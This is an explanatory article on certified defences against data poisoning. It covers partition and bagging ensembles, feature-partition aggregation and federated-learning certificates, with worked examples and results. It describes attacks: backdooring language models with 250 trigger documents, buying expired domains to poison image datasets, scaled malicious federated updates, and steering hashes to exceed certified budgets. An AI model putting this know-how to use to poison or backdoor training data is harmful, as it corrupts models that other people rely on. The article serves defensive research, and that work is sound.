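# Certified defences against data poisoning: what guarantees per feature, per sample and per client protect

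## Data poisoning and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes a machine learning model's training data, or what a participant contributes to its training, so that the trained model makes mistakes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attack. Untargeted attacks lower the model's overall performance, targeted attacks make it misclassify specific inputs, and backdoor attacks make it err only when an input contains a hidden pattern called a trigger.

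A small amount of bad data can be enough to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to the training data. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

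Defenders test most defences by running known attacks against a model. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited, so surviving the known ones is little evidence that a defence will withstand the next. A certified defence comes with a proof, usually for one prediction at a time, that no attack within a stated budget, known or unknown, could have changed the outcome.

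The budget usually counts features (input variables, such as a pixel or a sensor reading), samples (single training examples with their labels) or clients (participants who each bring their own data). This choice sets the certificate's unit, and each unit reflects a different assumption about the attacker.

### Three attackers and one table

The training set can be viewed as a table with one row per sample, one column per feature and one more column for the label. When several participants hold the data, each participant's rows form a block.

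The image attacker slips pictures into a dataset that other people scrape from the web. Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, and people download the pictures later, when they want to train on them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M or COYO-700M dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets examined. The new owner of a domain can serve any picture but cannot change the caption, which is in the published list. The attacker can thus change the features of some rows but not their labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on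 a web-scale dataset at the time. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some people have since begun to post corrupted material deliberately, in the hope that future models will learn from it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network in which each feature comes from its own sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify that feature in every record, both during training and when the model is in use. The attacker can therefore poison up to 100% of the rows, whereas guarantees stated in terms of rows typically hold only for poisoning rates below 1%.

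Tampering with a single sensor may be easy. In April 2026 the temperature reading at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport twice jumped to 22°C, and users of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 and $20,000 on those readings, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The French weather service filed a complaint. Some enthusiasts guessed that someone had heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer, though nobody had confirmed the cause. The suspected motive was to win the bets, but a model trained on that station's records would still have learned from the false values.

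The phone attacker works inside federated learning, a way of training a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it with phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. A server picks some of the phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains that model a little further on its own data and sends back the result, its update. The server then averages what it receives, giving more weight to phones with more samples:

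$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is phone $k$'s version of the model, $n_k$ is the number of samples it holds, and $n$ is the total. The average becomes the starting point of the next round, and the raw data never leave the phones. Ten years later, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still calls this scheme, federated averaging, "immensely popular".

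A server that never sees the data cannot check them either, and McMahan and colleagues treat corrupted updates as beyond their scope. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses them. Its attacker either compromises real phones or simulates many fake ones on a powerful computer. A malicious phone can add, delete or relabel any number of its own samples. It can also ignore its data and send a doctored update. In one attack the paper describes, malicious phones relabel cars with certain stripes as birds and then scale up their updates. Scaling counters the dilution from averaging. Among 1,000 phones of equal weight, an update multiplied by 1,000 reaches the shared model at its original strength. This attacker therefore controls a whole block of rows, including the labels, and also the updates themselves, which the table does not show.

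In practice these attackers would target different systems, but we can compare them using a toy training set with six samples, three features and three phones. Each cell lists the attackers who can change it.

| Sample | Held by | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone A | | sensor | | |
| 2 | Phone A | image | image, sensor | image | |
| 3 | Phone B | | sensor | | |
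| 4 | Phone B | | sensor | | |
| 5 | Phone C | phone | phone, sensor | phone | phone |
| 6 | Phone C | phone | phone, sensor | phone | phone |

### The definition, and where the unit enters

Write $D$ for the training set, $f_D$ for the model that a fixed training procedure produces from it, and $x$ for a test input. A certificate of radius $r$ at $x$ is a proof that

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every dataset } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le r.$$

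The prediction does not change for any $D'$ within distance $r$, even if the attacker chooses $D'$ with full knowledge of the data and the training procedure. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a definition of the same form, in which the attacker may also alter the test input.

Everything about the attacker's reach sits in the distance $d$. If $d$ counts the columns in which two tables differ, the certificate is per feature. If it counts rows, the certificate is per sample, and if it counts participants whose contribution differs, it is per client. The toy table gives these distances:

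| Attacker | Features changed | Samples changed | Clients changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Phone | 3, plus labels | 2 | 1 |

The sensor attacker has changed one feature in all six rows of the table. A per-feature certificate of radius 1 would cover this attack, but a per-sample certificate of radius 5 would not. The phone attacker's labels raise a different problem for per-feature certificates, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee assumes that the attacker changes no labels.

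*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it explicit that what gets counted is a choice. Its theorem divides a dataset into a part that the defender trusts and a collection of "objects" that an attacker may poison, and it works for any suitable distance between the clean and poisoned versions. The paper applies the theorem to graphs, where the objects can be the labels of the nodes or the links between them. The same proof covers both cases, but a certificate that counts poisoned labels protects against a different attacker from one that counts poisoned links.

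Even when two certificates use the same unit, they can count changes differently. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures the distance between two datasets as the number of samples that appear in one but not the other. Inserting an image adds one to this distance, while replacing an image adds two, because one sample is removed and another is added. A certificate of nine therefore covers nine insertions but only four replacements, and replacements are the only change the image attacker can make. Hammoudeh and Lowd also count changes to the test input, but a feature that the attacker alters in both the training data and the test input counts only once. This fits a sensor attacker, who still controls the sensor after training ends.

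The defender never has the clean $D$, only the dataset that arrived. The certificate still applies if the distance is symmetric. The defender computes it on the received dataset, and if the clean dataset lies within $r$ of that one, it is among the $D'$ that the proof covers, so a model trained on it would have given the same answer. No certificate can show that the attacker stayed within $r$. Evidence for that has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how many phones one person could plausibly register.

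### Unchanged, but not necessarily correct

A certificate guarantees that the attacker did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, writes that if the prediction is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways". For example, a model that answers "cat" to every picture has an unlimited certified radius on all of them. Rosenfeld still argues for an answer that poisoning cannot change in sensitive individual decisions, such as a loan or parole, where the worry is that somebody rigged the data to force a particular outcome.

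A guarantee of this kind is usually called "pointwise" because it concerns a single test input. Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier used "certified" to mean an approximate upper limit on a model's error over all test data. In their setting, the attacker adds poisoned points, and the defender discards outliers and fits a classifier to what remains. To bound the damage, Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with the training loss on the clean data, and then with the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together, which is at least as large because no point has a negative loss. They can then solve the resulting game, in which the attacker picks the worst points that get past the filter and the defender fits the best model to the result. The bound holds only if there is enough data for training and test error to stay close, and if the filter discards little that matters from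 the clean data.

For classifying handwritten 1s and 7s, the method certified at most 7% error with 30% poisoned data added, assuming an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%. On film reviews, where irrelevant features make attacks easier, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even against the idealised defender.

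A 7% limit on errors allows 70 mistakes in 1,000 without specifying which 70. This is adequate against an attacker who wants to ruin the model in general, but it doesn't protect any particular image, since that image may be among the 70. Rosenfeld objects to such bounds for this reason. According to Rose and Oprea, the most popular certified defences today train many models and take a majority vote. The certificates from such votes are typically pointwise, meaning that each applies to a single prediction.

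### Guarantees with and without a failure probability

Some certificates hold with certainty, while others hold with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, for some small $\alpha$ that the defender picks. The uncertainty comes from the defender's own calculations, not from whether the attacker gets lucky. Many defences define their prediction as the most common answer over a huge number of randomised models, too many to train, so the defender trains some and estimates the vote. Cao and colleagues' probabilistic variant works this way. With 1,000 phones and groups of ten, there are more than $10^{23}$ possible groups. An unlucky sample can make the vote look more lopsided than it is, which yields a radius that is too large. Sampling more models reduces that risk, but no finite number of samples removes it.

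Deterministic certificates avoid the estimate. Cao and colleagues' other variant puts each phone in exactly one group, so the server can train a model for every group and count the votes exactly. Rosenfeld instead replaces sampling with a mathematical bound that works because the classifier is linear. Deterministic certificates require perfectly repeatable training, because otherwise a prediction could change without an attack. For this reason, Levine and Feizi sort the samples before training and fix the random seed. Both kinds of certificate are common. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) tabulates fifteen earlier certificates, eight of which are deterministic. The distinction probably matters less in practice than the choice of unit, because a defender can use more computing to get a smaller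 $\alpha$ but not to turn a guarantee about rows into one about a column.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of a test input is the largest $r$ for which its certificate holds. It is a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. The smallest attack that works may be much larger, because most proofs allow for a worst case that no real dataset can produce. A single radius also covers only one kind of budget. An attacker may be limited both in how many samples they can corrupt and in how far they can change each one, so Rose and Oprea map out a region instead.

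Researchers describe a whole model by its certified accuracy at $r$, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. For example, suppose a model is tested on five pictures and the radii are counted in samples.

| Picture | Truth | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 4 |
| 2 | dog | dog | 2 |
| 3 | cat | cat | 0 |
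| 4 | dog | cat | 5 |
| 5 | dog | dog | 2 |

With no attack, four of the five predictions are right, so certified accuracy at 0 is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy. It falls to 60% at 1 and 2, because picture 3 no longer counts, and to 20% at 3 and 4, where only picture 1 remains. At 5 it is zero. Picture 4 has the largest radius but never counts, because the prediction its certificate protects is wrong.

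Rosenfeld's classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s keeps a certified accuracy of 75% when an attacker can flip 4% of the training labels. With that many labels flipped, an undefended network does worse than guessing.

Levine and Feizi point out that such figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget afresh on every test input. At a budget of three, the table above counts pictures 2, 3 and 5 all as lost. But flipping picture 2 might require changing three particular samples and flipping picture 5 three different ones, so an attacker who can change only three in total could not flip both. Accuracy under any single attack is therefore at least the certified figure, and often higher.

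## Guarantees per sample: splitting the training set and voting

When one model trains on a whole dataset, any sample can influence every prediction. Most per-sample certificates limit this influence by training many submodels on small pieces of the data and combining their predictions by vote. A poisoned sample then affects only a few submodels, which cannot change the result if the winning label leads by enough votes. The simplest version is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), from Levine and Feizi. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes such methods as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

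### Deep Partition Aggregation

The defender chooses a number of parts, $k$, and a hash function, which turns each sample into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ decides which part the sample goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 100,007 goes to part 7.

The defender then trains one submodel on each part. Each submodel gets its own fixed random seed, which keeps training repeatable and makes the submodels' mistakes less alike. Every submodel predicts a label for a test input, and the defender outputs the most common one. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of classes.

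Now suppose an attacker inserts or deletes $r$ samples in total. Each of them belongs to exactly one part, so at most $r$ parts change. A submodel whose part is unchanged comes out of training exactly as before and casts the same vote, so at most $r$ votes change. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the vote margin by two. The attacker can therefore cut the margin by at most $2r$. Writing $n_c$ for the number of votes for the winning label $c$, this gives a certified radius of

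$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The tie-break term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival label $c'$ comes earlier in the list, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The outer brackets mean rounding down.

Take 100 submodels, of which 70 predict "cat", 20 "dog" and 10 "deer". The margin is 50.

| Votes moved from cat to dog | Cat | Dog |
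|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 24 | 46 | 44 |
| 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 26 | 44 | 46 |

If cat comes before dog in the list, cat wins the tie at 45 and the radius is 50/2 = 25. If dog comes first, the radius is 49/2, rounded down to 24.

The argument does not depend on what the poisoned samples contain or how the submodels learn. It makes two worst-case assumptions, that every poisoned sample lands in a different part and that each one is enough to change its submodel's vote. The first is realistic, because an attacker who knows the hash function can adjust a few pixels until an image falls into whichever part they want, and would avoid putting two images in the same part. The second is often too pessimistic, since a submodel trained on hundreds of images may well vote the same way despite one poisoned image.

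### What the radius counts

When an attacker swaps one image for another, the pixel sum usually changes, so the hash may assign the new image to a different part. If part 7 loses an image and part 31 gains one, both submodels may change their votes. A replacement therefore counts as two changes, and the radius of 25 in the example covers 25 insertions or 25 deletions, but only 12 replacements.

Flipping a label is also formally a deletion plus an insertion, but it can change only one submodel. Levine and Feizi's hash depends only on the pixels, so the relabelled image stays in the same part of the training set.

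For the certificate to hold, the part a sample goes to must depend on that sample alone. If the defender instead dealt the samples out in order, the first to part 0, the second to part 1 and so on, an attacker could insert one image at the top of the list and push every later image into the next part. This would change the training data of all 100 submodels, so the certificate would not hold against even a single insertion.

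Gosch and colleagues apply the same rule to data whose samples are not independent, such as the links in a graph. The part to which an object is assigned must not depend on the value of any other object that the attacker may poison. Their method assigns each link to a part by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins, which is safe as long as the attacker cannot change those features.

If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust the images and use them more freely. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case sorts the images and deals them out in order, which is safe because the attacker can't alter them, and gives parts of equal size. Every submodel can also learn from all the images, using labels only from its own part. In their experiment on the digits 1 and 7, each part had only one label. The method first grouped the images into two clusters without looking at labels,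 then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which. It classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 flipped labels, 45.8% of the training set.

### Certified results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column below gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

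| Dataset | Training samples | Parts | Average submodel accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Radius for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

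With 3,000 parts, each MNIST submodel trains on about 20 digits and gets half of the test digits wrong. The vote is still right 93% of the time, because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits. The radius can never exceed $k/2$, so using more parts allows a larger radius but leaves each submodel with less data. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain in radius.

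The certificate covers nine inserted images, or 0.018% of CIFAR-10, but only four swapped images, or 0.008%. The latter is less than the 0.01% of a web-scale dataset that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could poison for $60. Percentages from a small dataset don't translate directly to a huge one, but the guarantee for photographs is small by comparison.

The label-only variant does much better on the same photographs. With 1,000 parts, it was 89.02% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld's earlier method. The guarantee is this strong mostly because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

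Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve the label-flip certificate by dropping the assumption that one flipped label is always enough to change a submodel's prediction. For each submodel, they compute how many flips it would take to change its prediction to each other label. Finding the fewest flips that would change the vote's outcome is then a version of the knapsack problem, with submodels as the items and label flips as the weights, and a computer can solve it quickly. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than splitting it into 1,000. That result is for infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to a simpler kind of model and so allow exact calculation. It suggests that splitting the data very finely is partly a way to make up for a crude proof.

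Training many submodels need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used smaller networks for smaller parts, dividing each layer's width by the square root of the number of parts. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images, 16 submodels took 2.9 hours to train in total, while a single full-width model took 5.3 hours. However, classifying 50,000 images took the submodels 78 seconds, compared with 14 for the single model.

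### Getting a larger radius from overlapping parts

DPA's proof assumes that the winning class loses every vote an attacker changes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, found that letting each sample influence several submodels can reduce the worst-case damage from an attack. The total number of submodels also grows, which offsets each sample's wider influence.

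Finite Aggregation first hashes the samples into $kd$ small parts, then copies each part into $d$ of $kd$ training sets. Each training set consists of $d$ small parts, so it still holds about $1/k$ of the data, as in DPA. Each sample reaches $d$ of the $kd$ submodels, the same fraction as in DPA. But those $d$ submodels may disagree, and a poisoned sample can take votes away from the winning class only in the submodels that voted for it.

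The paper illustrates this with a small vote. Suppose DPA has six submodels, three voting cat and one each voting dog, deer and bird. One poisoned sample can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which ties cat and dog at two each. Finite Aggregation with $d = 2$ has 12 submodels, with six votes for cat and two for each other class. Each part feeds two neighbouring submodels, and in this example no two neighbours both vote cat. One poisoned sample can therefore remove at most one cat vote and add at most two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four.

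To turn this into a certificate, the defender works out how much damage each small part $j$ could do in favour of a rival label $c'$:

$$w_j(c') = \sum_{i \in S(j)} \left(1 + \mathbb{1}[f_i(x) = c] - \mathbb{1}[f_i(x) = c']\right)$$

Here $S(j)$ is the set of $d$ submodels that train on part $j$, and $f_i(x)$ is the label that submodel $i$ predicts. Each submodel in $S(j)$ adds 2 to the damage $w_j(c')$ if it currently votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third label, and 0 if it already votes for the rival $c'$. The prediction withstands $r$ insertions and deletions if, for every rival, the $r$ largest values of $w_j(c')$ add up to no more than the vote margin over that rival, minus one if the rival would win a tie. Under DPA's proof, every part would count for the full $2d$.

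The largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All three used $d = 32$, which requires training 32 times as many submodels, each on as much data as a DPA submodel. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, certified accuracy at ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. In that setting, about 38% of the test images got a larger radius than DPA's proof would have given from the same votes, but the average increase was only 1.18 samples. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

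Wang and colleagues also measured how much certified accuracy understates accuracy under a single attack on the whole test set. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned sample, the certificates for individual images guarantee 67.85% accuracy. When they checked every part of the training set that the sample could have fallen into, the guarantee rose to 68.79%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a general certificate of this kind for DPA, which finds the smallest share of test inputs that stay correct when the attacker has one poisoning budget for all of them.

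### A second round of voting

In the 70-20-10 example, the ten deer votes do not help cat. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses such votes by holding a second round between the top two labels. A neural network scores every label, so a submodel that predicted deer can still vote for whichever of cat and dog it scored higher.

If eight of the ten deer submodels score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 78 to 22. The margin grows from 50 to 56, so moving 28 votes only produces a tie. If cat wins ties, the radius for the run-off is 28 instead of 25.

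However, the attacker now has other ways to win, and the certificate has to cover all of them. They could eliminate cat in the first round by moving both dog and deer above it, which in this example would take at least 38 changed votes. They could also replace dog with deer as cat's opponent, which needs only a few changed votes in the first round, and then beat cat in the final. That would take fewer changed votes than beating cat with dog only if more than 12 of the 20 dog submodels scored deer above cat. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a bound for each round and use the smaller one.

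The second round requires no extra training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, it beat Finite Aggregation with $d = 32$ at poisoning budgets of 15 or more, with 1/32 of the training. The gains are largest at large budgets, and at small ones it can do slightly worse than a plain vote because submodels that classify an input poorly now help determine its label.

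Rezaei and colleagues also trained 32 models on each part and averaged their scores before the vote. Together with the run-off, this gave a certified accuracy of 47.61% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation with about the same training compute. Most of that difference came from better submodels, since the run-off never added more than 3.7 points to the averaged models on CIFAR-10.

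There may be a theoretical reason for that. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean samples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. They proved this for several simple tasks, including one in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. If DPA splits the training set into parts of $n$ samples, it has $N/n$ submodels and can certify a prediction against up to half that many poisoned samples. If the conjecture holds in general, better voting can improve on DPA only by a constant factor, and there is more to gain from submodels that learn from fewer examples. By changing only how they augmented the training images, Wang and colleagues doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without losing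 accuracy.

### Bagging: subsets that probably miss the poison

DPA limits how many submodels a sample can reach by assigning it to a fixed place. Bagging does so by chance. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train each submodel on $s$ samples drawn at random from the $n$ in the training set, putting each sample back after drawing it. If $r$ of the $n$ samples are poisoned, the chance that a subset contains none of them is

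$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^s$$

With 60,000 training samples, 100 of them poisoned, and subsets of 100, this is about 85%. Most submodels never see any poison.

The prediction is the label that a submodel trained on a random subset is most likely to give. Let $p_1$ be the probability of that label and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. In the worst case, every subset that contains poison switches from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe against $r$ modified samples if

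$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^s\right)$$

In the MNIST-sized example, the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points to withstand 100 modified samples. With 70% for cat and 20% for dog, the certificate would cover 172. Jia and colleagues show that no larger radius is possible without assuming something about how the submodels learn. (Their exact formulas contain two tiny rounding terms, left out here.)

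A modified sample counts only once in this calculation because the random draw picks samples by their position in the list, so the modified sample appears in exactly the subsets where the original would have. DPA with 600 parts would also give each submodel about 100 samples, but a vote split 70% to 20% would certify the prediction against about 150 insertions and only 75 replacements.

In practice, the defender trains perhaps 1,000 submodels and uses their votes to compute a lower bound on $p_1$ and an upper bound on $p_2$ that hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For a single test input, with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the radius falls from 172 to about 130 if 700 submodels vote cat and 200 vote dog. If the bounds are too loose to separate the two labels, the method abstains.

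The more inputs the defender certifies using the same submodels, the greater the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore divide $\alpha$ among the test inputs, so that with 99.9% confidence all 10,000 certificates on MNIST are correct. A public service has no fixed number of inputs to divide by. In their paper on Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer deterministic methods.

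With 1,000 submodels, each trained on a subset of 100 samples, bagging reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned samples. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, it reached 96.95% against 50 poisoned samples. Earlier methods based on differential privacy and on randomized smoothing certified no predictions against that many.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend the proof to other ways of drawing subsets. They compare drawing with replacement, drawing without replacement, and including each sample independently with a fixed probability. The three performed almost identically. The largest difference was on the 1s and 7s with subsets of ten, where certified accuracy reached zero at 868 poisoned samples with independent inclusion and at 855 and 857 with the other two.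 Their radius for bagging, which they describe as tighter than Jia and colleagues', differs from it only by the two rounding terms, each smaller than $1/n^s$ and far too small to matter.

Knowing more about the attacker allows stronger guarantees. For instance, an attacker who can only delete samples is easier to withstand than one who can modify them, and Chen and colleagues derive separate bounds for six combinations of inserting, deleting and modifying. A defender who knows that some samples are clean can also add them to every subset. This increased certified accuracy at every budget tested, and it helped most when the random subsets were small.

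Finite Aggregation connects DPA and bagging. With $d = 1$ it is DPA, and as $d$ grows without limit it approaches a form of bagging in which each submodel includes every sample independently with probability $1/k$. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, DPA certified over 46% of test images at a budget of ten and about 34% at 20, while the random methods stayed below 40% and 25%. But replacing a sample uses one unit of the budget for the random methods and two for DPA. Against ten replacements, DPA therefore certifies only about 34%, compared with under 40% for the random methods, so its lead may disappear for an attacker who replaces samples, like the one who buys expired domains.

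### What a per-sample guarantee covers

A per-sample certificate covers any change to the content or label of a sample, as long as the number of changed samples stays within the certified radius. With DPA, this holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, but with bagging it holds only if the attacker doesn't know the random draws in advance. Otherwise they could poison the samples that appear in the most subsets.

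However, the certificate applies only to one exact test input, and a backdoor attacker changes that input by adding a trigger. A radius of 25 for a photograph of a cat does not apply to the same photograph with a sticker on it. The defender can calculate a new radius for the altered photograph, but it may be much smaller if the poisoned submodels have learned to react to the sticker. Wang and Feizi treat backdoor attacks as covered only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data, because a sticker that fools a cleanly trained model will also fool the certified one.

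Splitting the training set by rows gives no guarantee against the sensor attacker, because altering one feature in every sample corrupts every part. Splitting it by columns defends against this attacker.

A single contributor who owns many samples can also exceed the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, someone who supplied ten poisoned images would exceed a radius of nine. Hashing makes this worse by scattering a contributor's images across the parts. With 50 parts, a contributor of 500 images would almost certainly reach every submodel. The defender can prevent that by keeping each contributor's data in one part, provided they know who contributed what.

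## Guarantees per feature: splitting the columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd defend against the sensor attacker with Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which divides the columns of the training set among submodels, whereas DPA divides the rows. Each submodel trains on every sample and label but uses only a few features, and no two submodels share a feature. A falsified sensor can then corrupt one submodel completely without affecting the others.

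### How Feature Partition Aggregation works

Suppose an airport has 27 sensors and wants to predict whether ice will form on the runway overnight. The defender splits the sensors into nine groups of three and trains one submodel per group, using years of readings from those three sensors and a log of the nights when ice formed. Each evening, every submodel votes based on the current readings from its own sensors. Tonight seven vote for ice and two against.

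An attacker who controls one sensor can rewrite its entire history and also falsify tonight's reading. Only one submodel uses that sensor, so the other eight vote as they would without the attack. Each falsified sensor therefore changes at most one vote, and as in DPA, the certified radius is half the vote margin, rounded down. Here the margin is five, so the radius is two. With two falsified sensors, ice still wins by at least five votes to four.

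The guarantee holds however many nights are falsified, because an attacker who alters one sensor's reading in every row of the table still changes only one vote. The submodels can be neural networks, decision trees or anything else with repeatable training. Hammoudeh and Lowd also show that a plain vote allows no larger radius if a falsified feature can change its submodel's prediction to anything the attacker likes.

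### One count for training and test changes

Write $X$ for the table of training features, $Y$ for the column of labels and $x$ for the test input. Let $X \ominus X'$ be the set of columns in which two tables differ anywhere, and $x \ominus x'$ the set of features in which two test inputs differ. A prediction has certified feature robustness $r$ if

$$\left|(X \ominus X') \cup (x \ominus x')\right| \le r \quad \text{implies} \quad f_{X',Y}(x') = f_{X,Y}(x)$$

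(In the paper's version, the true label stands on the right-hand side, so the definition applies only to correct predictions.)

If the attacker falsifies the history of sensors 3 and 8 and tonight's readings from sensors 8 and 14, the total is three corrupted sensors, because sensor 8 counts only once. Ordinary poisoning changes only the training data, an evasion attack changes only the test input, and a backdoor attack changes both. The same proof covers all three attacks, because a submodel's vote stays the same whenever its own features are intact in both the training data and the test input.

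If an attacker puts a sticker on the test image, a DPA certificate no longer applies, because every submodel uses the whole image. But an FPA certificate still applies if the sticker covers no more pixels than the certified radius, even when the attacker has put the same sticker on every training image.

Each CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the three colour values of a pixel count as one feature. On this dataset, FPA with 180 submodels certified 41.0% of predictions at a radius of 25 pixels. No sticker of that size, whatever its shape or pattern, could change those predictions, even if the attacker also altered the same 25 pixels in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million pixels in total. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the only earlier certified defence against all three kinds of attack limited the overall size of the change rather than the number of pixels altered, and its largest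 reported radius on CIFAR-10 amounted to about three arbitrarily altered pixels.

The guarantee covers changes to 1.25 million pixels only if they are all in the same 25 positions. An attacker who altered one pixel in each of 26 images, at a different position each time, would exceed the radius with 26 pixels. The image attacker from the first section can change all 1,024 columns by replacing a single picture, while the radius can never exceed half the number of submodels. The definition also compares only tables with the same number of rows, so it does not cover inserted or deleted samples.

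### Comparison with randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no other method that certified this kind of robustness, so they compared FPA with randomized ablation. Levine and Feizi had introduced randomized ablation separately from DPA, and it was the leading certified defence against an attacker who alters a limited number of features, and only in the test input.

To classify an image with randomized ablation, the defender makes up to 100,000 copies, keeps a few randomly chosen pixels in each and masks the rest. One model, trained on masked images, labels all the copies, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. An altered pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. If each copy keeps 15 of 1,024 pixels and the attacker alters ten, about 86% of the copies contain no altered pixel. The other 14% could all switch from the most frequent label to the runner-up, so the prediction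 is safe if its lead is more than about 28 percentage points. Bagging relies on the same reasoning, applied to samples instead of pixels. Unlike bagging, randomized ablation uses the same model every time, and poisoned training data could corrupt that model. Its certificates also have a small probability of being wrong, which Hammoudeh and Lowd set at 0.01%, whereas FPA's are deterministic.

The table gives the median certified radius over each test set. A wrong prediction counts as a radius below zero, so a median of 13 means the model classified at least half of the test images correctly with a radius of 13 or more.

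| Dataset | Task | Features | FPA submodels | Median radius, FPA | Median radius, randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
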